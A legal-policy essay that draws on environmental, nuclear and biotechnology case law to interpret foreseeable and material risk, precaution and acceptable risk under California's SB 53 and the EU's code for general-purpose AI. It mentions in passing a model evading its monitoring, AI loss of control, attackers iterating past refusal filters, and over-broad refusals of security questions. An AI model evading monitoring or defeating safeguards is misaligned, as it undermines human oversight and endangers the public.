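SB 53 also requires that the developer's model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and *Ethyl* helps in interpreting that phrase. The manufacturers argued that lead from petrol had to be dangerous "in and of itself". The D.C. Circuit disagreed. If airborne lead adds 30 micrograms to a given quantity of a person's blood, and food adds another 30, neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. The court compared isolating the effect of the petrol to isolating the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose.

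A model that supplies one missing step to someone building a weapon could likewise make a material contribution, even if the same advice would be harmless to someone who lacked the other steps. But even under the *Ethyl* reasoning, the model must contribute "materially", which means adding something that matters to the result. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information also still applies.

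Developers may respond that restraint would be pointless because a competitor's model would give the same help. A version of that argument is now before the courts. On February 12, 2026, EPA finalised the repeal of its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and of the vehicle standards that depended on it. The repeal took effect on April 20 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). States, cities and environmental groups have challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post hostile to the challenge, quotes the challengers' July motion, in which they say that EPA partly justified the repeal by calling the regulation of vehicle emissions "futile".

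By mid-August the court had neither ruled on the merits nor set a timetable for briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) from Watts Up With That?, which also opposes the challenge. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* treats the courts' response as an open question. The outcome could matter for AI because the finding rested on a section of the Clean Air Act that, according to *Ethyl*, contains the same danger test as the section on fuel additives. Until a court rules, the repeal shows a change in the agency's position, not in the meaning of "endanger". In California, the law's text is also an obstacle to the futility argument, because the exclusion for public information does not cover help available only from other AI models.

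### A worked illustration

The *Ethyl* approach can be put into numbers, although the court offered no formula and left each combination of risk and harm to the facts of the case. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a regulator thinks that a 1-in-20 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people is just serious enough to count. Multiplying the two gives five expected deaths a year. If the required probability falls in proportion as the harm grows, the threshold moves like this:

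| Deaths if the event happens | Yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.6 billion |

Suppose two groups of experts disagree about the yearly probability that someone will, with a model's help, start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. One group puts it at 1 in 1,000, which gives 100 expected deaths a year and is far above the threshold. The other puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, which gives 0.1 and is far below it. Whether the risk counts then depends on how the regulator averages the two estimates. The arithmetic mean gives about 50 expected deaths, so the risk counts. The geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by large factors, gives about three, so it doesn't.

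A lawyer for the developer can't dismiss the risk by showing that the lower estimate is probably right. If the pessimists' figure has a 5 percent chance of being correct, the expected deaths come to just over five, and the risk still counts. The argument therefore has to be about whether the higher estimate deserves any weight, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it.

The last row of the table shows that, without such a check, anyone can win the argument by imagining a bigger disaster. If that disaster is human extinction, almost any probability above zero is enough.

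### Where European and Australian courts draw the line

European judges have been more explicit about the minimum evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and leave doctors with fewer effective drugs. The Council had imposed the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee advised that the evidence did not justify it.

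In *Pfizer*, the judges distinguished a risk that science supports but has not fully demonstrated from a hypothetical risk, which rests on conjecture. Only the first can justify a precautionary measure. The data available at the time must support the risk, but regulators need not wait until the harm becomes plain. The outcome of the case means that a provider can't make a systemic risk hypothetical just by finding respectable scientists who doubt it. *Pfizer* was about what public institutions may do, while the AI Act has the provider assess the risk first, but a European court would probably start from the same distinction when it interprets "reasonably foreseeable".

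*Waddenzee* (2004) went further in favour of precaution. Dutch authorities had been licensing mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. The European Court of Justice held that they had to assess the fishing properly unless objective information ruled out a significant effect on the site, and could approve it only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that the site would be safe. No frontier model could pass that test today, but the judges based it on the Habitats Directive, which lets authorities approve a project only once they have ascertained that it will not harm the site. The AI Act has no comparable approval step for general-purpose models, so an official who cited *Waddenzee* to argue that providers must remove all reasonable doubt would be adding a duty that legislators did not enact.

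An Australian judge offered a more portable test in *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006). Telstra, a telephone company, wanted to put up a mobile phone base station in a Sydney suburb, and the council refused after residents worried about radiation. Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court held that the precautionary principle applies only when two conditions are met:

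- there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage;
- there is considerable scientific uncertainty about that damage.

If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, who has to show that the threat does not exist or is negligible. Telstra won because the expected emissions were far below the national safety limit, so the residents' fear, however sincere, was not evidence of a serious threat. Preston put the burden on industry only after someone had produced evidence of a threat, whereas OSHA had lost the Benzene case for putting it on industry from the start.

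SB 53 does not shift the burden of proof, so an Attorney General who sues would ordinarily have to prove the violation. Preston's order of questions is still a good one for a company's own risk assessors to follow. They should first ask whether there is credible evidence of a serious threat, and only then treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

### Black holes in court

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few people warned that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, sued in Hawaii, arguing in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that the American agencies that helped pay for the collider should first have prepared an environmental impact statement. The judge dismissed the case because the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider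 a "major Federal action" under the relevant statute.

Wagner appealed and lost again in 2010, this time for lack of standing. To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. The appeals court held that a speculative fear of future harm does not count as such an injury. It added that the European laboratory CERN controlled the collider, so nothing the American government did or failed to do would cause the end of the world, and no order against the government would prevent it.

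The injury from an extinction-level disaster is too speculative for a lawsuit beforehand, and nobody would be left to sue afterwards. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* raises this problem for AI, now that executives of leading companies describe their own technology as a possible threat to humanity, and the lawyers in its headline answer "not so fast". But standing is mainly an obstacle for private citizens in federal court. California's legislature gave its Attorney General the power to enforce SB 53. A state official who sues in state court over an unpublished framework does not have to show a personal injury, so *Sancho* is a poor defence against such a suit.

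Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt more directly with the theory. A German citizen had asked it to make her government act against the experiments. In 2010 the court declined to take up her complaint because she had not explained coherently how the damage would happen. General distrust of established physics was not enough. The scale of the feared damage did not excuse her from explaining it either, because anyone could then stop any research by predicting a large enough catastrophe, and this reasoning also answers the last row of the table.

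Physicists also had a very long record of similar events that caused no disaster. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. No comparable record exists for frontier models, which have existed for only a few years and keep becoming more capable. Without one, it is harder both to prove that the danger is real and to dismiss it.

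In the successful environmental cases, the harm was already established. Lead was known to poison people and asbestos to cause cancer, so the argument was about whether a particular source delivered enough of the substance to matter. In the collider cases, every step leading to a black hole disaster was theoretical. By that measure, a biological attack should be the easiest AI catastrophe for a court to accept as foreseeable, because diseases are known to kill and the dispute is about how much a model helps the attacker. Mass deaths from a model that escapes control involve more untested steps, though each lesser incident that confirms one of those steps would narrow the difference.

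The cases support treating "foreseeable" and "material" in SB 53 as separate requirements, as American courts try to give each word in a statute its own meaning. "Foreseeable" would require a mechanism that evidence supports at more than one point, which excludes claims of the collider type. "Material" would require a large enough combination of probability and severity, as in *Ethyl*. The statute's casualty and damage thresholds still apply, so a smaller harm falls outside the definition however certain it is.

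### Evidence that stands in for accidents

Capability tests, near misses, expert forecasts and companies' own statements now serve as evidence in place of the usual accident reports. The researchers in the lead case had a similar mix of evidence. J. H. Knelson, who directed EPA's human studies laboratory, explained that toxicologists can control the dose but have to extrapolate from animals to people, while epidemiologists study real populations but struggle to prove causation. The D.C. Circuit thought the best evidence came from relating the different methods to one another.

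Capability tests are the closest thing AI safety has to toxicology. Evaluators can set the conditions, for example by asking a model to help with steps towards a weapon or to break into a practice network, but they have to extrapolate from the test to a real attacker with limited skill, money and patience. A strong result shows that the model can supply one part of a catastrophe, but not how often someone will try to cause one.

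Tests that find no harm also need careful interpretation. In *Reserve Mining* the trial court commissioned a study of tissue from people who had drunk Duluth's water for years. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, said beforehand that if it found no asbestos he would conclude there was no danger so far. It found virtually none, and the plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to prove anything. The Eighth Circuit gave the result some weight without treating it as conclusive. AI developers and their critics could avoid a similar dispute by writing down before a test what result would change their minds.

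Near misses can give early warning of wider harm, as factory workers' exposure did in the lead and asbestos cases. The majority in *Ethyl* valued studies of heavily exposed workers because they indicated what might later happen to everyone else. A model that evades its monitoring during real work provides a similar warning, and the incident is better evidence of how safeguards fail than a laboratory exercise. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would die if a more capable model did the same.

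Expert forecasts are the least certain of the four. The D.C. Circuit would consider even "guesstimates" of harm, so long as the agency reasoned from them. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, complained that EPA had rejected one study because it did not control for other sources of lead, then relied on others with the same flaw. His complaint also applies to anyone who uses AI forecasts selectively. A company that rejects pessimistic forecasts because they are guesses can't base its own case on optimistic forecasts that are also guesses.

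Companies' own statements are strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable. A developer that has told the public its models might help someone build a biological weapon can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. Such statements are weaker evidence that a risk is material. An executive who says "our technology could one day threaten humanity" is talking about future systems, and may have commercial or political reasons for saying it. A dated internal assessment of a particular model would be far more useful to a court than an interview.

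### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle is incoherent. If the mere possibility of serious harm is a reason not to act, it is also a reason not to regulate, because regulation creates its own risks. The principle then forbids every option, including doing nothing. People think it gives guidance only because they notice some dangers, usually vivid or recent ones, and overlook others.

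The environmental cases give him plenty of support. In *Reserve Mining*, the steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the lake water would, and the Eighth Circuit found some merit in the argument. Huch (2024), in *Asbestos releases in Silver Bay, Minnesota*, reports that later studies did not establish that swallowing the fibres posed a serious threat. Later research on children amply justified removing lead from petrol, but refiners turned to other additives, including MTBE, which contaminated groundwater. McGarity, in *MTBE*, lists the decision to phase out lead among five points at which a different choice could have prevented or reduced that crisis. Deregulation carries risks too. Resources for the Future, in *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, expects the repeal of American vehicle and power plant standards to increase pollution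 that contributes to death and disease.

Legislators rarely enact the precautionary principle in the form Sunstein attacks. Congress told EPA to look at fuel additives, not to prevent every possible harm, and to ban an additive only after finding that its likely replacement would not be as dangerous. The D.C. Circuit noted that this requirement did not strictly apply to lead, because EPA was only limiting it. SB 53 is narrower still. It names a few kinds of catastrophe, and the tests in *Pfizer* and *Telstra* would screen out fears unsupported by evidence. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can assign reliable probabilities.

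The reply works better for some duties than for others. A requirement to publish a safety framework is unlikely to cause a disaster of its own, so a developer would have a weak case that compliance is risky. But a provider might comply with the European duty to mitigate systemic risk by making a model refuse questions about software vulnerabilities, which would hinder both attackers and the people trying to fix the vulnerabilities before they can be exploited. A provider that counts only the attacks it prevents would make the mistake Sunstein describes.

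## Deciding how much precaution is enough

Once a safety rule covers a risk, a developer has to know how far to reduce it. The developer can always add another test or filter, and no frontier AI statute specifies when it may stop.

Nuclear law is the closest precedent, because legislators wrote its main safety standards before any commercial reactor had suffered a major accident. When the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required the Atomic Energy Commission to find that a plant would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but it did not define "adequate".

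### Permission in stages

The first contested licence under the 1954 Act was for a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. Engineers had little experience with breeders, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted in 1955. The Commission's own safety advisers would not vouch for the design. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway, and three trade unions challenged it.

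In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Atomic Energy Commission by seven votes to two. The majority held that the law let the Commission permit construction once it had enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, and leave the definite safety finding until the company applied to operate the finished plant. Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor design was changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem while building. The company was spending its money at its own risk, since the Commission could not treat that investment as a reason to grant the operating licence. Even with a licence, the operators would have to raise the power gradually, with a public hearing at each stage.

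Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought this unrealistic. The Commission had admitted that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. He wrote that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" and that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side.

The company got its operating licence. On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant in its reactor, Fermi 1, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The builders had added the zirconium late in the project as an extra safety measure. No dangerous release reached the public. The accident supports Douglas's point that the Commission had let the company build before anyone understood how the reactor could fail. But the reactor was running well below full power at the time, so the accident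 also supports the Commission's gradual approach.

A regulator could treat the training of a frontier model like construction and its release like operation. The comparison is weakest for training. An unfinished reactor contains no nuclear fuel, but thieves can steal a partly trained model and employees can misuse it, so there is less reason to delay the safety finding. Douglas's worry about momentum applies more strongly to models than to reactors, because a developer spends heavily on training before anyone can test the finished model, and under the American state laws the developer, rather than an agency, decides whether to release it.

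### When cost may count

By the 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over licensing reactors, and it had to decide when to make owners improve plants it had already approved. In 1985 it adopted a rule that it would normally order such a change, called a backfit, only if the extra safety justified the cost. It exempted changes a plant needed to meet existing safety requirements, but meant to weigh cost when deciding whether to make those basic requirements stricter.

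The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). Judge Abner Mikva divided the NRC's powers into two tiers. The agency *must* ensure adequate protection, and it can't consider cost when it defines that standard or applies it to a plant. It *may* also require safety beyond that level, and then it can weigh costs against benefits. Mikva relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor observed that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". According to NRC guidance on backfitting, the agency rewrote the rule in 1988 to keep cost out of the first tier, and the new version survived a further challenge.

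The division is less strict than it sounds. Mikva accepted that adequate protection does not mean "zero risk" and that the NRC has to decide what it includes. A regulator worried about expense could set the adequate level low and weigh costs openly for everything above it. The ruling usefully requires the regulator to defend the adequate level on safety grounds alone, but it doesn't set that level.

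The D.C. Circuit took a similar approach in another 1987 case, *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. The case concerned vinyl chloride, a gas that factories use to make plastics and that can cause liver cancer. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set a limit with "an ample margin of safety", but scientists could not identify a level of exposure that carried no risk. The environmental group argued that only zero emissions would meet this standard. EPA argued that it could require only the reductions that the best available technology could achieve, if going further would cost far too much for the benefit.

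Judge Robert Bork, writing for all eleven judges who heard the case, rejected both positions. He repeated the Supreme Court's remark in the Benzene case that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so EPA did not have to ban every emission. But EPA had never decided whether the emissions it allowed were safe. Its lawyer had conceded at the hearing that if a pollutant was known to do harm at 100 parts per million, and technology could reduce it only to 99, the agency could set the limit at 99. Bork required EPA to decide first, on health grounds alone, what level of risk was acceptable. It could then add a margin for scientific uncertainty, and could consider cost and feasibility when choosing its size.

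The court left EPA to decide how much risk was acceptable. *Determining an acceptable level of risk* (Travis and Hattemer-Frey, 1988) took up the same task soon afterwards. In 1989 EPA settled on a presumptive ceiling for the most exposed person: a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000.

Bork's order of steps would expose a common weakness in safety claims about AI. A developer may be able to show that its safeguards are the best in the industry. That resembles meeting EPA's best available technology standard, but it does not establish that the model is safe enough with those safeguards.

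### Precaution that follows the science

German law set a more demanding standard. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A farmer who lived within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar sued to stop it. The court hearing the appeal asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether parliament should have written more specific rules for such a dangerous technology.

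The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the open-ended wording. The judges compared three ways in which a legislature can tie safety to technical progress:

- "Generally recognised technical rules" let an official ask what most practising engineers accept, but the rules lag behind new technology.
- The "state of the art" does not depend on general acceptance, so it keeps up better, though officials and courts find it harder to establish.
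- "Existing scientific knowledge" goes further still, and requires the precautions that current science considers necessary.

Under the third standard, the authority must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers can't yet build it. EPA's example of 99 parts per million would fail this standard too.

The judges accepted the vagueness on practical grounds, reasoning that fixed technical limits in the Act could soon be out of date and would hold back improvements in safety. An open standard lets officials tighten precautions as knowledge grows, which the court called "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious, much as the American judges had reasoned about lead in *Ethyl*.

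No precaution removes every possibility of an accident. The court held that once an accident is practically excluded, by a standard of "practical reason", everyone has to live with the remaining uncertainty. German lawyers call this the residual risk, though Marburger (1981) deplored the variety of terms that writers on nuclear law used for it. The concept explains why a licence can be lawful although nobody can promise safety. It doesn't help much in deciding a disputed case, because anyone who calls a risk "residual" is asserting that the precautions are sufficient without showing why.

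In 1985 Germany's Federal Administrative Court had to apply the standard to a planned reactor at Wyhl. It held that officials must look beyond known dangers and consider harm that science can neither confirm nor rule out, using theoretical calculations as well as engineering experience. An AI company applying this approach couldn't dismiss loss of control merely because it had never happened, but it would still need stronger grounds for suspicion than the bare conjecture that European judges rejected in *Pfizer*.

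The Wyhl ruling combined this broad duty with light judicial review. The judges held that courts should not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own, according to a court letter quoted in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief against another nuclear plant. The court upheld the permit, but the reactor was never built. An article on the judgment, *Gestuftes Genehmigungsverfahren, Schadensvorsorge, verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolldichte* (1986), singled out its treatment of precaution and judicial review as influential even outside nuclear law.

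Later German cases dealt with deliberate attacks, which are more relevant to AI than burst pipes. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *BVerwG 7 C 39.07* (2008) allowed a neighbour of a nuclear waste store to challenge its protection against terrorism. But the same court's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) held that officials may treat a deliberate plane crash as a residual risk for buffer storage areas at a decommissioned plant. The same kind of attack can therefore require precautions at one site and not at another. By analogy, a developer could not treat misuse by terrorists as a residual risk for all its models simply because terrorists are outside its control.

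Kalkar also did not turn out as Douglas would have expected. Builders finished the reactor in 1985 at enormous cost, but the state government withheld the final permission. The plant never ran and is now an amusement park.

### Calculating accidents that had not happened

Under legal standards such as "adequate" and "practically excluded", engineers had to show that a disaster was improbable when there had been no disasters to count. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which models a hypothetical accident as a combination of smaller failures that people have observed.

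An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each branch. To estimate the chance that a whole system fails, they use a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the pumps, valves and switches that could cause it. Engineers developed the method before any commercial reactor had melted down, but they could draw on many past pump failures.

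Suppose, with invented figures, that a major pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 1,000, and the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material 1 time in 10. The chance of a major release is 1 in 10 million a year. But if 1 pipe break in 100 also cuts power to both the cooling and containment systems, the chance is at least 1 in 100,000 a year, about a hundred times higher. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and a calculation that treats the systems as independent leaves it out. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a cable fire that disabled many safety systems at once.

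Later that year, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen had directed. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the figures and the comparison. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the basic method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

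Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe break that regulators had focused on. Its ranking of the dangers therefore held up better than its overall probability estimate. A rough risk model from an AI developer can likewise help identify the weakest safeguard, even if nobody should believe the overall probability it produces.

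In 1986 the NRC used the method to define how safe a nuclear plant should be. Its goal was that reactor accidents should raise a neighbour's risk of accidental death by no more than 0.1 percent, and that operating the plant should raise the local risk of dying from cancer by no more than 0.1 percent. The table uses round figures for the ordinary risks, and its numbers of residents are invented.

| | Death soon after an accident | Death from cancer |
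|---|---|---|
| People considered | Within about 1 mile | Within about 10 miles |
| Ordinary risk per person per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 percent of that risk | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Residents (invented) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Average deaths at the limit | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 5 years |

An engineer can use the goal to calculate how rare a major release must be. If a release would give the average neighbour a 1-in-20 chance of dying soon afterwards, meeting the goal of 1 in 2 million per year means having no more than one release in 100,000 years, because 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 20 is 1 in 2 million. The NRC's goals are policy targets, not a legal definition of adequate protection, so a plant can fall short of them without breaking the law.

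The cancer column depends on another estimate. Regulators have generally assumed that the risk from radiation rises in a straight line from zero, so that even a tiny dose does some harm. Bork had noted the weakness of such assumptions in the vinyl chloride case, writing that a straight-line estimate shows risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic". In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the straight-line model and the practice of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to finish revising its regulations within eighteen months. An open standard can therefore become looser or stricter without a change in the statute. Under Mikva's ruling, better evidence about low doses could justify changing what counts as adequate protection, but savings for reactor owners could not.

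### "Acceptable" risk in the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the nuclear approach than the American state laws do. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin, and may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

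The margin has to allow for the possibility that a model will become more capable after the assessment, that the testers failed to draw out everything it can do, or that users will get around the safeguards. These are good reasons for a margin, but the code gives no number for the margin or for the acceptable risk.

One of the chapter's recitals invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. But it says only that companies should take account of trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. This supports an official who thinks a company has overlooked a danger more than one who accepts the company's list of dangers but wants stronger mitigations.

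The code also calls for "state of the art" methods, especially in evaluating models, meaning methods at the forefront of research and technology, ahead of ordinary best practice. This is at least as demanding as the middle standard in *Kalkar*. But using state-of-the-art methods does not prove that the risk is acceptable. If a company uses the best tests and filters available, and its own results still show that a novice could get substantial help with a biological weapon, it has met the standard for methods but should not release the model under the code's separate rule on risk acceptance.

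A company could rightly object that the European Commission can't simply adopt the American ban on considering cost, because the EU is not licensing reactors and under EU law burdens should generally be proportionate. But the company may still proceed only if the risk is acceptable, so if it relied on the cost of further safeguards, it would also have to explain why the remaining danger was acceptable.

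### Why the reactor figures transfer badly

An event tree for an AI-assisted epidemic is easy to draw, but its probabilities are hard to estimate. In the tree, someone decides to make a pathogen, gets past the model's safeguards, receives help that matters, succeeds in the laboratory and releases something that spreads. Reactor analysts had maintenance records for valves, but nobody has comparable records for most of these steps, and experts don't agree that the list is complete. For loss of control, they don't even agree on what the steps would be.

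Safeguards against people also differ from valves because an opponent can study why a safeguard held and try again. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of harmful requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, and one person who finds a reliable method can publish it. Every copy of the model may have the same weakness, which would be a common-cause failure on a larger scale than is possible in a power station.

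The NRC wrote the 0.1 percent goal for people living near a plant, but a widely available AI model can affect anyone. A yearly risk limit of 1 in 2 million, applied to about 340 million Americans, would allow 170 expected deaths a year from each model. One catastrophe every thousand years that killed 170,000 people would just meet that limit. A regulator might decide to accept this risk, but would need a separate argument for it, because the NRC set its goal for a much smaller group.

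Supporters of safety cases reply that a reviewer can judge an argument without a reliable overall probability. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might claim that its model can't give a novice useful help with a pathogen, then set out the tests behind that claim and the assumptions behind the tests. The EU code similarly requires a company to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has left and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasoning.

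The record of safety cases is mixed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that its safety case had many errors because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An outside reviewer could partly correct for this assumption in an AI company's safety case, but would also have no past AI catastrophes to consult and could overlook the same danger the company missed.

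Even without knowing any failure rates, an outsider can use dated documents to check whether the company set its limits before it saw the test results. If the company raised a limit after the model had crossed it, it should have to point to new evidence about the danger. The money already spent on training should not count as a reason, just as the Supreme Court told the Atomic Energy Commission to ignore money already spent.

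## Deciding whether a new danger fits a definition written earlier

Nuclear regulators knew they were trying to prevent radioactive material from escaping a reactor. Legislators who wrote the frontier AI statutes had to guess what form a catastrophe would take, and a court may later have to apply their words to something they never pictured. Lawmakers who regulated biology had the same difficulty. Some defined the danger by the purpose of the work, some listed the organisms or techniques that worried them, and some chose broad words and left judges to decide what they covered.

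### Defining a danger by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, a year before researchers made the first genetically engineered bacterium. Article I forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It names no organism or technique, so a state that assembled a virus from mail-order DNA for use in war would breach it, just as one that grew anthrax for that purpose would. Member states have confirmed at their review conferences that the convention covers later advances in biology.

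Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, the same virus sample can be lawful or unlawful depending on why someone has it. In 2011 it emerged that two research teams had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. The scientists wanted to know which mutations to look for in the wild. Nobody seriously suggested that they were building a weapon, so Article I did not prohibit the work, though an accidental leak might have started a pandemic.

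Defensive research is even harder to classify. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials called the work protective. Critics replied that Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention separately bans delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. The convention has no inspectors to settle the dispute.

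A purpose test would do little to control AI developers, because they don't build models to cause catastrophes. If anyone has a hostile purpose, it is usually a user.

### Defining a danger by a list

The American "select agent" rules take the opposite approach, so a laboratory can find out whether it has to register by checking the organisms it holds against a list. In 1995 an Ohio man with white supremacist connections bought plague bacteria by mail order, and Congress responded by telling health officials to list the most dangerous organisms and control their transfer. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

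Officials can list only what they know about. In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Officials did not add it to the list until later that month.

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires a risk assessment before anyone releases one, but an annex lists exempt techniques, including "mutagenesis". For decades, breeders had used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in plants, then kept the plants with useful mutations. After 2001, scientists developed tools that could change DNA at a chosen point, which is also mutagenesis in the ordinary sense of the word. A French farmers' union and eight associations went to court over herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, arguing that the exemption should not cover the newer methods. The French government answered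 that the new mutations resembled those that arise by chance.

The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018) favoured the union. The judges thought the word "mutagenesis" alone was inconclusive, so they turned to a recital that describes the exempt techniques as having "a long safety record". The new techniques had no such record and could produce modified varieties much faster. The judges also held that an exemption from a protective law must be read strictly. They treated the absence of experience with gene editing as a reason to keep it subject to the law, without finding that it was dangerous.

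Many scientists thought this absurd. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Professor Jansson, who was growing a gene-edited cabbage: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." His complaint is partly justified, because a plant's risks depend on its genes and how people grow it. But the judges had to apply a directive that granted exemptions by technique, and they could hardly have invented a different system.

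### How much change makes an old technique new

Breeders also adapt their old methods, so the French courts needed to know how much a method could change before it lost the exemption. The dispute was about random mutagenesis *in vitro*, in which breeders treat cells in a dish and then grow a whole plant from them. In the European Court of Justice's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2023), the judges held that a modified technique loses the exemption only if someone establishes that the change is likely to produce genetic modifications that differ in their nature or in the rate at which they occur. If any change were enough, breeders could hardly improve their methods. Growing cells in a dish was not enough to remove the exemption, because the legislature had exempted other techniques that involve it.

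The judges worried about new kinds of organisms reaching the market "under cover of" a familiar technique. In *Ad hoc expert opinion on the judgment*, written for Germany's nature conservation agency, Spranger (2023) interprets the phrase as a warning against deliberate disguise.

The 2023 test could help with AI models, although it doesn't bind anyone applying SB 53. A California developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A sensible way to apply that phrase is to ask whether the change is likely to give the model abilities that differ in kind from those the developer has already assessed, or that work at a very different speed. A small change to the training could therefore count as substantial, while a large change to the user interface might not.

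The same reasoning applies to SB 53's exclusion for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". Suppose that every fact a model gives a would-be poisoner is in some library, but the model also picks out the relevant facts and corrects the person's mistakes as they work. A broad reading of the exclusion would protect the developer because the facts are public, but a strict reading would exclude only the facts and not the tailored help, which nobody can get from a library. The strict reading is better because the Act covers "expert-level assistance", not merely facts.

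### What the legislature changed in 2026

The EU eventually rewrote the rules for plants in its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on June 17. The regulation defines a "category 1" plant as one that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and it limits the size and number of genetic changes. Plants that meet these limits are exempt from the GMO rules once an authority has confirmed their status. Plants with more complex changes stay under the older law, as do plants edited to tolerate herbicides, so a gene-edited version of the rapeseed in the French case would still need authorisation.

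The legislators relied on a 2021 European Commission study, which concluded that the old requirements could be disproportionate given the safety evidence then available. Those requirements were also hard to enforce, because laboratories can't always tell an edited plant from a natural mutant. The Commission may now update the criteria as science advances, but it must publish a report showing that plants meeting the new criteria would still pose risks similar to those of conventional plants.

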